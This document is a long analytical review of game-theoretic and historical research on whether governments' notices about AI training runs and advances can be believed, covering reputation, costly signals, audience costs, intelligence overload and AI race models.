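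This uncertainty helps because it makes every announcement plausible from an honest player. If the others thought an honest player would never say something, saying it would mark the speaker as an opportunist. Governments know little about what a rival's laboratories can do, so AI may meet this condition. But the others must also be able to compare announcements with what happens later. They can do this for a pledge to let foreign visitors into a data centre, but hardly for a denial of a secret training run.

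Repetition can also restrain governments that send no notices. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, repeats Baliga and Sjöström's arms race indefinitely. If either side arms, both arm from then on, except for governments whose cost of arming is so high that they would never arm. The fear of starting a race then deters some governments that would have armed in a one-round game, provided *δ* is above 1/2.

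Suppose costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prize for arming alone is 0.1 and the loss from falling behind is 0.5. By Balsgaard's formulas, 17% of governments arm if the game is played once. If it repeats with *δ* at 0.9, 6% arm in the first round. With *δ* at 0.5, 10% do, which is every government whose cost is below the prize. Balsgaard also found that pacifist governments, which would never arm, make a race more likely. They are half of the governments in this example, and if their share rose to 70%, the share that arms would rise from 6% to 8%, because an aggressor would run less risk of retaliation.

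In Balsgaard's model, each side learns after every round whether the other has armed. A government that trains an AI model in secret would face no retaliation until its rival found out, so the fear of a race would restrain it less.

### What honest governments lose to false accusations

In the model so far, only liars risk losing their credibility. But a rival that can't check a notice has to rely on hints from intelligence, and these will sometimes wrongly suggest that an honest government lied. Let *f* be the probability that an honest notice leads to an accusation the rival accepts, and let *q* now be the corresponding probability for a false notice.

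If one accepted accusation ends trust for good, false accusations reduce the value an honest government can expect from its credibility. With *δ* at 0.9 and counting the current year, that value is 10 without false accusations, 9.2 if *f* is 1%, and 7.4 if *f* is 4%.

False accusations also make lying more attractive, because honesty no longer protects the government's name and there is less of it to protect. The condition for honesty becomes

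*g* ≤ (*q* − *f*) × *δ* × *v* / (1 − *δ* × (1 − *f*)).

With *q* at 5%, the largest lie the government avoids falls from 0.45 to 0.33 when *f* is 1% and to 0.07 when *f* is 4%. If honest and false notices lead to accusations equally often, the government has no reason to avoid any lie.

A rival could react less harshly and overlook some accusations, but the penalty must still be large enough to deter lying. Lying raises the risk of an accusation by *q* − *f*, so to deter a lie worth *g* the penalty must be at least *g*/(*q* − *f*). An honest government incurs that penalty with probability *f*. If *q* is 5% and *f* is 1%, deterring a lie worth 0.2 requires a penalty of at least 5. An honest government then loses at least 0.05 a year on average, a twentieth of what its credibility is worth.

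This calculation assumes that the rival judges each notice separately. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who cannot see each other's actions clearly. If they could, more patience, shorter rounds and faster reporting would all have the same effect. With unclear information their effects differ, and faster reporting can make cooperation harder.

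To see why, suppose 50% of false notices and 10% of honest ones lead to accusations, and the rival again wants to deter lies worth 0.2 to the government. If the rival reacts every year, an honest government loses 0.05 a year on average. If it reviews notices every two years and withdraws trust only when both led to accusations, an honest government loses 0.05 every two years. The rival must keep its suspicions to itself until the review, because a government that knew its first notice had led to no accusation could lie in its second without risk.

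A review every two years does little to deter lying if lies rarely come to light. With probabilities of 5% and 1%, two accusations in a row are so unlikely that the penalty would have to be worth 500 years of credibility to deter lying, and a government with *δ* at 0.9 has only about ten years' worth to lose.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that applies to every arrangement of this kind, including those in which a neutral mediator collects all the evidence. They define the detectability of a deviation as a measure of how much it changes the odds of what others observe. On average over the game, the gain from deviating can be no larger than

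√( *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ).

If detectability is very small compared with 1 − *δ*, the players can do little better than if they met only once. For notices, detectability is (*q* − *f*)²/(*f* × (1 − *f*)). When *q* is 5%, detectability is 0.16 if *f* is 1% and 0.0026 if *f* is 4%, which is about 62 times smaller. To make up for this drop through patience alone, a government that looks about ten years ahead would have to look more than 600 years ahead.

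Sugaya and Wolitzky apply their limit to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the other scores −1. Each player's action produces a signal that is sometimes wrong. When *δ* is 0.9 and signals are correct 90% of the time, the limit allows both players to cooperate in more than 99% of rounds. If signals are correct only 55% of the time, both can cooperate in fewer than half of the rounds. If *δ* is also lowered to 0.5, they can do so in under 10%.

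### Whether the record belongs to the country or its leader

In the honesty condition, a government is one player that stays around to face the consequences of a lie, but leaders leave office. Suppose a leader has a 75% chance of still being in power next year and doesn't care what happens after leaving. The leader's *δ* then falls from 0.9 to 0.675. With a 50% exposure probability, the largest lie deterred falls from 4.5 to about 1.0.

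Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, compare a case where a reputation for honesty belongs to the country with one where it belongs to the individual leader. In the second case, citizens have a reason to remove a leader who is caught bluffing, and the fear of removal gives leaders a reason to be honest. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home. AI notifications from a leader whom nobody can remove would therefore be less credible.

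Researchers disagree about which of the two is closer to the truth, and some doubt that such records matter much. Most of their evidence concerns reputations for resolve, meaning willingness to risk war, so it applies to honesty only by analogy.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue in *Revisiting Reputation* that reputation belongs to the country. They studied 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, including threats and displays of force as well as fighting. A country that had yielded in a dispute the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years, even after they allowed for how often it got into disputes. The effect did not differ significantly according to whether the leader who had yielded was still in power. It was weaker, but still present, among countries that had only watched the dispute. These are correlations,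 and countries that yield may differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth take the middle position that reputation attaches to whoever has the most influence over the decision. They ran two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries and one about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Respondents drew strong conclusions from a country's past conduct even when a different leader had been in charge. Having the same leader added an effect about half as large, which grew when the leader had more influence over foreign policy. The respondents came from the general population, so the results are weaker evidence about how governments judge each other.

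In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. As Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo summarise his argument, leaders attribute an adversary's backing down to circumstances and its standing firm to character. If the same were true of honesty, a rival would attribute a false notice to bad character and an honest one to convenience. Governments would then find a reputation for honesty easy to lose and very hard to earn.

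Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that critics should look for evidence before a crisis begins. By the time it does, leaders have already used the adversary's past conduct to judge its interests, so they discuss new information instead. Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before that crisis began, Argentina's foreign minister had concluded from earlier British retreats, including Suez and Rhodesia, that Britain would not fight.

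### Whether a good record on missiles helps with AI

Scholars also disagree about whether a reputation carries over from one issue to another. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that reputation has weaker and more complicated effects than its defenders suppose, and that all but the newest states have several reputations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results partly support them. A country that had yielded over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over other matters had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

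Goldfien, Joseph and McManus find in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that even a leader's choices at home can shape expectations abroad, if the leader risks losses like those in an international crisis and the domestic issue is prominent enough. By that standard, a leader who admitted a damaging failure at home might gain some credibility for notices to a rival.

A rival could learn little about a government's AI notices from decades of accurate missile notices, even if reputations did carry over from one to the other. Radar would have exposed a false notice of a missile launch at once, so the record doesn't show whether the government tells the truth when its rival can't check.

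A reputation can also go out of date. Sartori (2016) found in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* that states do not acquire useful reputations for resolve if their willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes. A moderate chance of change helps states acquire them, because a state that expects to become weaker builds its reputation while it can. An AI advance that shifts the balance of power could change what a government gains from lying, and its past honesty would then be a poor guide to its current honesty.

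### When a company knows the truth

Renshon and colleagues note that an organisation can have a reputation too. This matters when a government has to take a company's word about a training run. If reputations attach to the actors who influence decisions, a rival should judge a notice partly by the company's record, including what it has told customers and regulators.

A government may pass on a company's false denial in good faith. If the rival blames the government, an honest government loses credibility, but governments then have a reason to inspect their companies before vouching for them. If the rival blames only the company, the government's notices about other companies remain credible. But the company may care little whether a foreign government believes it, and its *v* in the honesty condition would then be close to zero unless its own government punished it for the lie.

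## Models of statements that are costly to make or to break

In the reputation models, a government that lies risks only its credibility. A government can also stake other things on a notice, such as money, technical secrets or its leader's career. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this idea to Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to show how states could make their commitments more believable by limiting their own choices. Much of the later theory concerns threats and needs some changes to fit a notice meant to calm a rival.

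### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon built the standard models. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a test of endurance between two leaders, either of whom can attack, back down or escalate at any time. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, a penalty from the domestic audience that grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. The side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down. Fearon inferred that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

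Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. A leader ties hands by creating an audience cost, which the leader suffers only after failing to follow through. A leader sinks costs by paying at once, for instance to mobilise troops. In these models leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, although this makes war more likely. Real signals often mix the two. Mobilisation costs money whether or not war follows, and it also improves the chance of winning one. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) includes both effects in one model and finds that bluffing becomes possible again.

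### Why paying in advance does not prove restraint

Suppose a government sends a notice meant to show restraint, and its rival must decide whether to trust it. The government scores 0 if the rival distrusts it, 3 if the rival trusts it and it keeps its word, and 10 if the rival trusts it and slows down but it then betrays the rival. Only an exploitative government would try for the 10, because a restrained one sees no gain in betrayal.

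If sending the notice costs 2, a restrained government ends up with 1 and an exploitative one with 8, so both send it. If the cost rises to 4, the restrained government would end up with −1 and stays silent, but the exploitative one still ends up with 6 and sends it. No up-front cost deters the exploitative government without also deterring the restrained one. Any cost between 3 and 10 deters only the restrained one, so the rival should then read the notice as a warning.

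A penalty for betrayal works differently, because a government that keeps its word never incurs it. If the penalty is *P*, betrayal yields 10 − *P* and honesty yields 3, so honesty yields more once *P* exceeds 7. If betrayal is discovered only one time in ten, the expected penalty is *P*/10, so *P* must exceed 70. The honesty condition in the previous section has the same form, with lost credibility as the penalty.

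Even a penalty large enough to deter cheating does not reveal which kind of government sent the notice. An exploitative government that is certain to face a penalty of 8 for breaking its word still sends the notice, because being trusted and behaving well earns it 3, while being distrusted earns it 0. A rival that was 60% confident that the sender was the restrained kind therefore stays at 60%. But the rival can safely relax, since both kinds of government now keep their word.

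Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) expands Fearon's two kinds of cost to four, classified by when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The table gives CSET's examples, and its last column applies each kind of cost to the scores above, assuming that betrayal is always discovered.

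| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Quek's military example | CSET's AI example | Cost that stops betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base in another country | Building facilities to test AI systems | No amount |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres over time | No amount |
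| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public threat | A public commitment to test AI models | More than 7 |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Bomb shelters for civilians | Investing in AI models that people can interpret | More than 7 |

Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because a government that goes to war recovers some of the money through smaller losses, while a bluffing government recovers nothing. To signal restraint, a government would have to spend money that it recovers by leaving the rival alone. CSET's example fits this only loosely, because a developer gains from understanding its models whether or not its government behaves well.

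A sender may stop incurring installment costs, and Quek observes that the signal may then need tied hands to support it. In survey experiments with 1,707 American adults, Quek found that all four kinds of cost made a threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Quek did not test promises of restraint in these experiments.

### When taking a risk builds trust

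Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is more hopeful about signals that are costly to send. In Kydd's model, two trustworthy states that distrust each other can build trust if trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones are. Kydd uses it to discuss Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

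The scores above do not meet Kydd's condition. Being trusted is worth 3 to a restrained government and 10 to an exploitative one, so the exploitative government would accept the greater risk. The condition can hold if an exploitative government does well without trust. If it expects to win an open race, for example, it might score 8 even when its rival distrusts it. Trust would then add only 2 to its score, compared with 3 for a restrained government, so only the restrained government would gain by sending a signal that lowers the sender's score by 2.5.

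The usefulness of a costly notice depends on how badly an exploitative state needs its rival to relax. If the rival could sabotage its data centres or catch up within months, the exploitative state has a strong need for the rival's trust and will give almost any costly notice that a restrained state would give. If it is far ahead and hard to stop, it may not bother to pretend. Costly notices therefore separate the two kinds of state best when the rival can do least about an exploitative one.

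Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over how common such signals are. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, expect conflict even between states that mean no harm. Their opponents argue that harmless states should always be able to find a signal that is costly enough to be believed but not too risky to send.

### Why it is harder to reassure than to threaten

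Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that existing models of reassurance overstate how easily a state can show good intentions, and that it is easier to show a willingness to fight. A leader who intends to fight loses nothing by promising it as loudly as possible, because they will never face the penalty for backing down. A bluffer who wants to be believed must promise just as loudly and risk the full penalty. Military preparations also help the leader who intends to fight, since they will use the troops they have moved.

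Yoder examines the usual signals of reassurance (arms cuts, arms control, defensive weapons, trade and support for international institutions) and finds that most of them leave even an honest sender poorer or less secure. For example, a state that gives up weapons to reassure one rival also lacks them against every other state. Restrained states therefore tend to send only small signals, which exploitative states can copy at little loss.

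Changes in power also make reassurance harder. A rising state that plans to exploit its rival later has good reason to cooperate now, because bad behaviour would provoke the rival while the rival is still strong enough to respond. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. American observers could learn little from its cooperation with American-led institutions, because a hostile China would also have cooperated until it was stronger. Changes in power do not weaken a rising state's threats in this way, because a state that is willing to fight today will be more willing once it is stronger. A government that notifies a rival of a large algorithmic advance also reveals that it is rising, which weakens any assurance in the notice.

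A sender can also misdescribe its purpose. In the 1930s Nazi Germany told the Allies that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. A government that admits to a fine-tuning run can likewise say that the model will look for flaws in the government's own networks when it will really attack the rival's. States that bargain through threats have less reason to mislead in this way, since they get the best concessions by admitting which issues matter most to them.

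Yoder thinks that reassurance is still possible, and that a rival can make it easier by hedging. If the rival keeps some limited protection whatever it hears, a hostile sender gains less by pretending. Suppose that hedging cuts the reward for betrayal from 10 to 5 and the reward for honest cooperation from 3 to 2. The penalty needed to stop betrayal then falls from 7 to 3, or from 70 to 30 if only one betrayal in ten is discovered. In exchange, the rival gives up some of the benefit of relaxing.

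### Do audiences punish broken commitments?

Tied hands need somebody to impose the penalty. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the history of crises since 1945 for leaders whose publics punished them, or whom they feared would punish them, simply for failing to carry out a threat. They found hardly any in cases that included the Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis. They give four reasons, and each has a counterpart for AI notices:

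- Leaders avoid clear commitments. An older study that Snyder and Borghard cite found no threat in twentieth-century crises that bound a leader who was not already bound. A government that had promised not to train a dangerous model could likewise say that it had only fine-tuned one.
- Publics care more about the policy than about consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for an empty threat. Voters who benefit from a secret AI lead may not mind that a rival heard something false about it.
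- Publics care about their country's honour whether or not a leader has made a threat, so the statement itself adds little.
- Authoritarian governments do not read democratic politics as the theory assumes. A rival that does not expect voters to punish a lie will not be reassured by the prospect.

Quek reports that the historian Marc Trachtenberg, in a 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, also found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

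Defenders reply that the evidence is biased. Leaders who would be punished heavily for an empty threat avoid making one, so audience costs may influence leaders even when historians never see one punished. Snyder and Borghard credit this argument to the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, who suggested looking instead at whether fear of punishment shaped leaders' decisions during crises. Snyder and Borghard did this and still found little evidence that it had. They agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think leaders do so because empty threats are bad policy.

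Fearon had already acknowledged in 1997 that leaders often make vague threats and later back down, which his model does not predict. He suggested that they might hedge for other reasons, such as fear that an ally would treat a firm threat as permission to start a fight. Quek adds that threats can be credible without large audience costs because they carry other costs. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy moved the families of American personnel out of the Guantánamo base, which would have reduced the cost of a war. In response to the fourth objection, Quek cites newer research suggesting that authoritarian leaders can face audience costs too.

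*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which leaders who intend to cooperate can reveal this simply by saying so, if competition forces companies to make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation. This mechanism does not depend on angry voters. An AI pledge might work this way if companies cancelled projects or signed contracts because of it, but they would be very unlikely to do so for a notice the two governments kept secret.

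These replies mostly defend the idea that threats create audience costs. Yoder argues that a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary, and survey experiments have mixed results on how far promises of restraint create audience costs. Allies might punish a broken promise because it makes them doubt promises made to them. But this threat of punishment only matters if the allies are important to the sender, able to leave, and unhappy about the betrayal, and few allies would mind the betrayal of a shared rival.

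### What could make an AI notice costly

A government that announces an algorithmic advance could describe the method, so that its rival can check the advance by trying the method out. Sharing the method also shrinks the lead that a betrayer would exploit. In the example, if sharing cut the reward for betrayal from 10 to 1 and the reward for honest cooperation from 3 to 2, even an exploitative government would keep its word. But a government could share a method it no longer needs and keep a better one secret, and a government that denies having run any training has no method to share.

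Admitting to an accident in its own military laboratory embarrasses a government at home. The government therefore has little reason to invent one, and a rival can infer that the admission is probably true. The admission is much weaker evidence of restraint, since an exploitative government can have accidents too and may admit to one to seem open. If the notice stays secret, the government faces no embarrassment.

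Legal liability comes closer to the penalty in the example. A government could require the head of an AI company to sign the information behind a notice, under a law that punishes false statements. Prosecutors can demand records and question employees, so they are more likely to uncover a lie than a foreign intelligence service is. If the chance of uncovering a lie rose from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to stop a betrayal would fall from 70 to 14. But a government is unlikely to prosecute a lie it ordered, so legal liability does more to stop a company from deceiving its own government than to stop that government from deceiving a rival.

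A pledge can also limit a government's freedom of action. A government that promises never to fine-tune a model for attacks on foreign networks gives up a tool it could have used against other countries, but only if it keeps the promise. When nobody can check the pledge, a government can accept it and break it in secret without giving up anything, so a rival learns little from seeing a government accept it.

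The third case study in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, on companies that develop large language models, treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as a costly signal of its commitment to safety, since an earlier release could have brought in revenue. Anthropic could not recover the lost revenue by behaving well later, so the cost was closer to money spent in advance than to a penalty. A company with other reasons to wait could have done the same. Outsiders could see when Claude came out, but they largely had to take Anthropic's word for when it had been ready and why the company had waited.

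CSET warns that companies may understand such costs differently from governments, and that their interests may conflict with those of their home countries. A rival should therefore be careful about treating a company's sacrifice as evidence of its government's restraint. CSET thinks commitments gain credibility when public and private leaders send compatible messages. It also recommends that governments rehearse signals in exercises and talks with competitors, because a receiver without enough context may misread a signal.

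### When one state may soon dominate

Every penalty discussed so far has to be large compared with what the sender could gain by betrayal. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a case where that gain could be enormous. The United States is on course to get AI systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. These systems would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting control over outcomes across every form of power. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible. But a rival that feared for its survival might attack first, so they ask how the United States could show that it would not use the advantage to destroy other states' independence.

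They identify two problems. The power-shift problem is that a signal must still bind its sender once the sender has become far stronger. A sum that looks huge today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. The type-shift problem is that a restrained government may not stay restrained, because leaders are replaced and great power may change the people who hold it.

Their formal model has the same structure as the example above. If the rival launches a preventive war, both sides lose *c*. If the rival does not attack and the United States exploits its advantage, an aggressive government gains *V* and the rival loses *B*, which is larger than *c*. Peace is worth zero to both. Setting *c* to 3 and *V* to 7, and adding 3 to each of the sender's scores, gives the 0, 3 and 10 used earlier.

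Patell and Guest prove that sunk and installment costs cannot separate aggressive governments from restrained ones in this model. An aggressive government gains more by avoiding the war, so it will copy any signal that a restrained one would find worth sending. Tied hands and reducible costs keep both kinds peaceful if the penalty is at least *V*. Tied hands can also separate the two if an aggressive government prefers an early war to keeping its word, because it fears that leaving its advantage unused would let its rival catch up. If the penalty is also at least *V* + *c*, which is 10 in the example, that government has no reason to send the notice, but sunk costs still cannot separate the two.

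Their model of type shift shows how little doubt can undo a signal. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival holds back only if *p* × *B* is no more than *c*, or

*p* ≤ *c* / *B*.

If losing its independence would be 20 times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, it will tolerate up to a 5% chance of losing it. Even if the original notice was completely convincing, a 1% risk each year that the government turns aggressive would add up to almost 5% over five years.

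Audience costs look weak under these conditions. American voters might not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer need those governments. Patell and Guest think some cost would remain, since the United States might prefer a world in which it is prosperous and admired to one it has to rule by force, but they judge that this is probably too little to make a promise credible on its own.

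Some proposals rely on penalties that do not depend on anyone's opinion. In an escrow arrangement, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked a rival. Somebody would have to decide how many chips are enough and whether the United States ever gets them back, and a dominant state might be able to seize them. More speculative designs include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that disable American assets if the United States strikes first. Congress could make betrayal harder by requiring a say in any first strike and earlier notice of covert operations.

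Some of these penalties suit AI better than a penalty for a false notice would. An open attack is visible, so the holder of the chips would know when to seize them. But nobody may ever discover a fine-tuning run that the sender denied. Covert use of AI falls between the two in how easy it is to detect, because the sender would try to hide its role.

Another approach is to make betrayal technically impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with an attack on another state's independence. Patell and Guest note that developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo this training. The United States would have to prove that nobody had altered the model since it was trained, and that it had no other powerful model in secret. A rival could not check for a secret fine-tuning run, so the guarantee would still depend on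 the trust it was meant to replace.

They still give ordinary diplomacy a role. They class private assurances as cheap talk, but think that years of consistent statements can shift a rival's beliefs a little. In talks, the two sides can also identify where both would benefit from AI, such as in curing diseases, and negotiate costlier commitments. Each government can learn whether its rival believes it and whether the rival is thinking of acting first. Regular contact also helps with type shift, because the rival hears from the current government instead of relying on an old promise.

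The effect of a modest assurance depends on how certain the rival is of the danger. Patell and Guest stress that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would misuse it. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 30%, 50% and 40%, so that it sees a 6% risk of losing its independence, and would act first if the risk were above 5%. If a notice and the talks around it lowered the chance of misuse to 25%, the risk would fall to 3.75% and the rival would hold back. If the rival were sure that the United States would gain the advantage, the same notice would lower the risk only from 40% to 25%, and the rival would still act.

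## Models in which a notice makes matters worse

In most of the models so far, a notice that fails to convince a rival has no effect on it. But a sceptic can argue that such notices do harm, because they take up analysts' time, give liars an easy way to deceive, and, when true, may frighten a rival into racing harder.

### When noise does harm

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a single decision-maker who reasons correctly never does worse, on average, for having extra free information, because they can ignore it. A rival that receives a worthless notice can likewise act as if it had never arrived. This conflicts with the simplest argument that notices make matters worse, which is that uncheckable notices only add noise.

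*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that the result that extra information does no harm holds for a decision-maker playing against nature, but may fail when there are several players or when people reason imperfectly. So a sceptic needs a further premise, perhaps that the rival has too little time to sort the notices, misreads them, or faces others who react to what it knows.

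Suppose an intelligence office can investigate 100 items a year. It normally follows leads from its own sources, and one in 20 uncovers an event that matters, so it finds five a year. Another government then starts sending it 1,000 notices a year, ten of which concern events that matter. A quick reading picks out nine of those ten, but also 99 of the other 990. Because the events leave little trace, investigating a notice that matters settles the question only one time in four. Investigating one of the selected notices therefore succeeds one time in 48, less than half as often as following a lead.

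The office should ignore the notices, and it will still find five events. It does worse only if it feels obliged to look at them, perhaps because no official wants to have overlooked a warning. If it spends half its investigations on notices, it finds 2.5 events through leads and about one through notices. Even if it only reads the notices, and reading each one takes a fiftieth as long as an investigation, reading 1,000 takes as long as 20 investigations, which would have found one event.

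If the government had sent only 100 notices, including the same ten, the quick reading would pick out 18, and half of those would matter. An office that investigated all 18 and used its other 82 investigations on leads would find more than six events. With these figures, notices are worth investigating if there are fewer than about 370. Two governments could therefore gain from agreeing which events deserve a notice. A government with something to hide could bury its important notices among hundreds of trivial ones. That would cancel the benefit, but an office that could stop reading the notices would still find its five events.

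Misreading can hurt even an office with plenty of time. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) point out in *Value of Partial Information* that Blackwell's theorem assumes the receiver knows how the information was produced. The rival in the earlier example is 60% sure of the sender's restraint and relaxes above 70%. It believes that restrained states send a certain notice 90% of the time and exploitative ones 45%, so the notice raises its belief to 75% and it relaxes. If exploitative states also send the notice 90% of the time, its belief should have stayed at 60%. It gains 3 from relaxing towards a restrained state and loses 7 from relaxing towards an exploitative one, so it loses 1 on average each time it makes this mistake. If its figures had been right, it would have gained only 0.5 on average by relaxing.

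If those are the only two possibilities, the rival should act on the notice only when it is at least 71% sure of its 45% figure. It has little basis for that confidence, because nobody sees how often exploitative states send false notices. This is probably the most serious form of the noise argument.

### When doubt keeps the peace

A government's rivals can also react to what it knows, or to what it reveals. *Positive value of information in games* shows that these reactions do no harm in games where one outcome is best for every player. In such games, the best result available with more information is at least as good for everyone as any equilibrium with less. This does not cover two governments that both want to lead, because no outcome is best for both.

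Baliga and Sjöström give an example in which secrecy about weapons prevents a war. A strong state is thinking of attacking a weaker one that may have a secret weapon. A greedy state attacks when it thinks the weapon is unlikely, say below a 30% chance. A fearful one attacks when it thinks the weapon is likely, say above 60%. If the weaker state runs a modest programme with a 40% chance of producing the weapon, and keeps the result secret, neither kind attacks. If technology or inspectors revealed the truth, the greedy kind would attack if there were no weapon and the fearful kind if there were one.

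An uncheckable notice could do similar damage without settling the matter. Raising the strong state's estimate from 40% to 65% would be enough. But the result depends on the weaker state not knowing which kind of strong state it faces. If the weaker state has no weapon and knows that the strong state is fearful, it does best to prove that it is unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Saddam Hussein, who did not reveal that he had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s or that he lacked them later in the decade. The doubt did not protect him in 2003, when the United States invaded with the stated purpose of disarming Iraq.

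### When the truth speeds up a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that teams racing to build the first powerful AI can be in more danger if they know more about each other. In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range that starts at 0, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster that hits everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team's AI works. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

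Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, which gives it an expected score of almost 0.3. If it stays behind, the leader has a 60% chance of success, which is worth 0.5 to the other team, so its expected score is 0.3 and it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would overtake it. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 means a 40% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means 80%.

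Armstrong and colleagues compare this with teams that know only their own capability and with teams that don't know even that. For two teams, their model gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
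| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

If the teams exchanged true notices and fully believed them, they would go from knowing only their own capability (the fourth column) to knowing both (the fifth). With an enmity of 1 and a range of 0 to 4, that nearly triples the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, so the winner takes risks only when both teams are weak. If the teams know both capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the race is close. If the range of capabilities is already wide, doubling it cuts the chance that both teams are weak to a quarter, but only halves the chance that they are close.

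Openness is safer, however, when enmity is low and the range of capabilities is narrow. With an enmity of 0.5, the range has to be narrower than about 1.67. In a narrow range, cutting corners can make up for most differences in capability, so a team that knows only its own capability takes large risks unless it is near the top.

In this model the higher score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a lead matters. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 6. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a range of 0 to 1.44, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above 6. If luck matters a good deal, cutting corners gains a state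 little, and two states that know they are close become careful much faster than two states that have to guess.

Even at very high decisiveness, openness is more dangerous only if the range of capabilities is wide enough. In the plotted case, the two risks are both about 49% when the higher score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers must search a wide range of ideas. By that description, an AI race that depends on scaling up known methods is more decisive than one that depends on finding new ones. Notices of algorithmic advances may therefore do the least harm while important advances are hard to predict.

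A sceptic cannot simply add these results to the noise argument, because a rival that ignores a notice does not learn from it that the race is close. Both arguments can apply only if the rival believes alarming notices and discounts reassuring ones. That is plausible, because a government that wants to look weak has no reason to exaggerate its progress. But a government that foresees the reaction will avoid sending alarming notices unless an agreement obliges it to.

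### What the race models leave out

Both models assume that a state far behind gives up and lets the leader be careful. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They also chose it more often after their opponent had. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a game, but they suggest that a true notice of a large advance could be as dangerous as news of a close race.

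Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and did not set off such a race.

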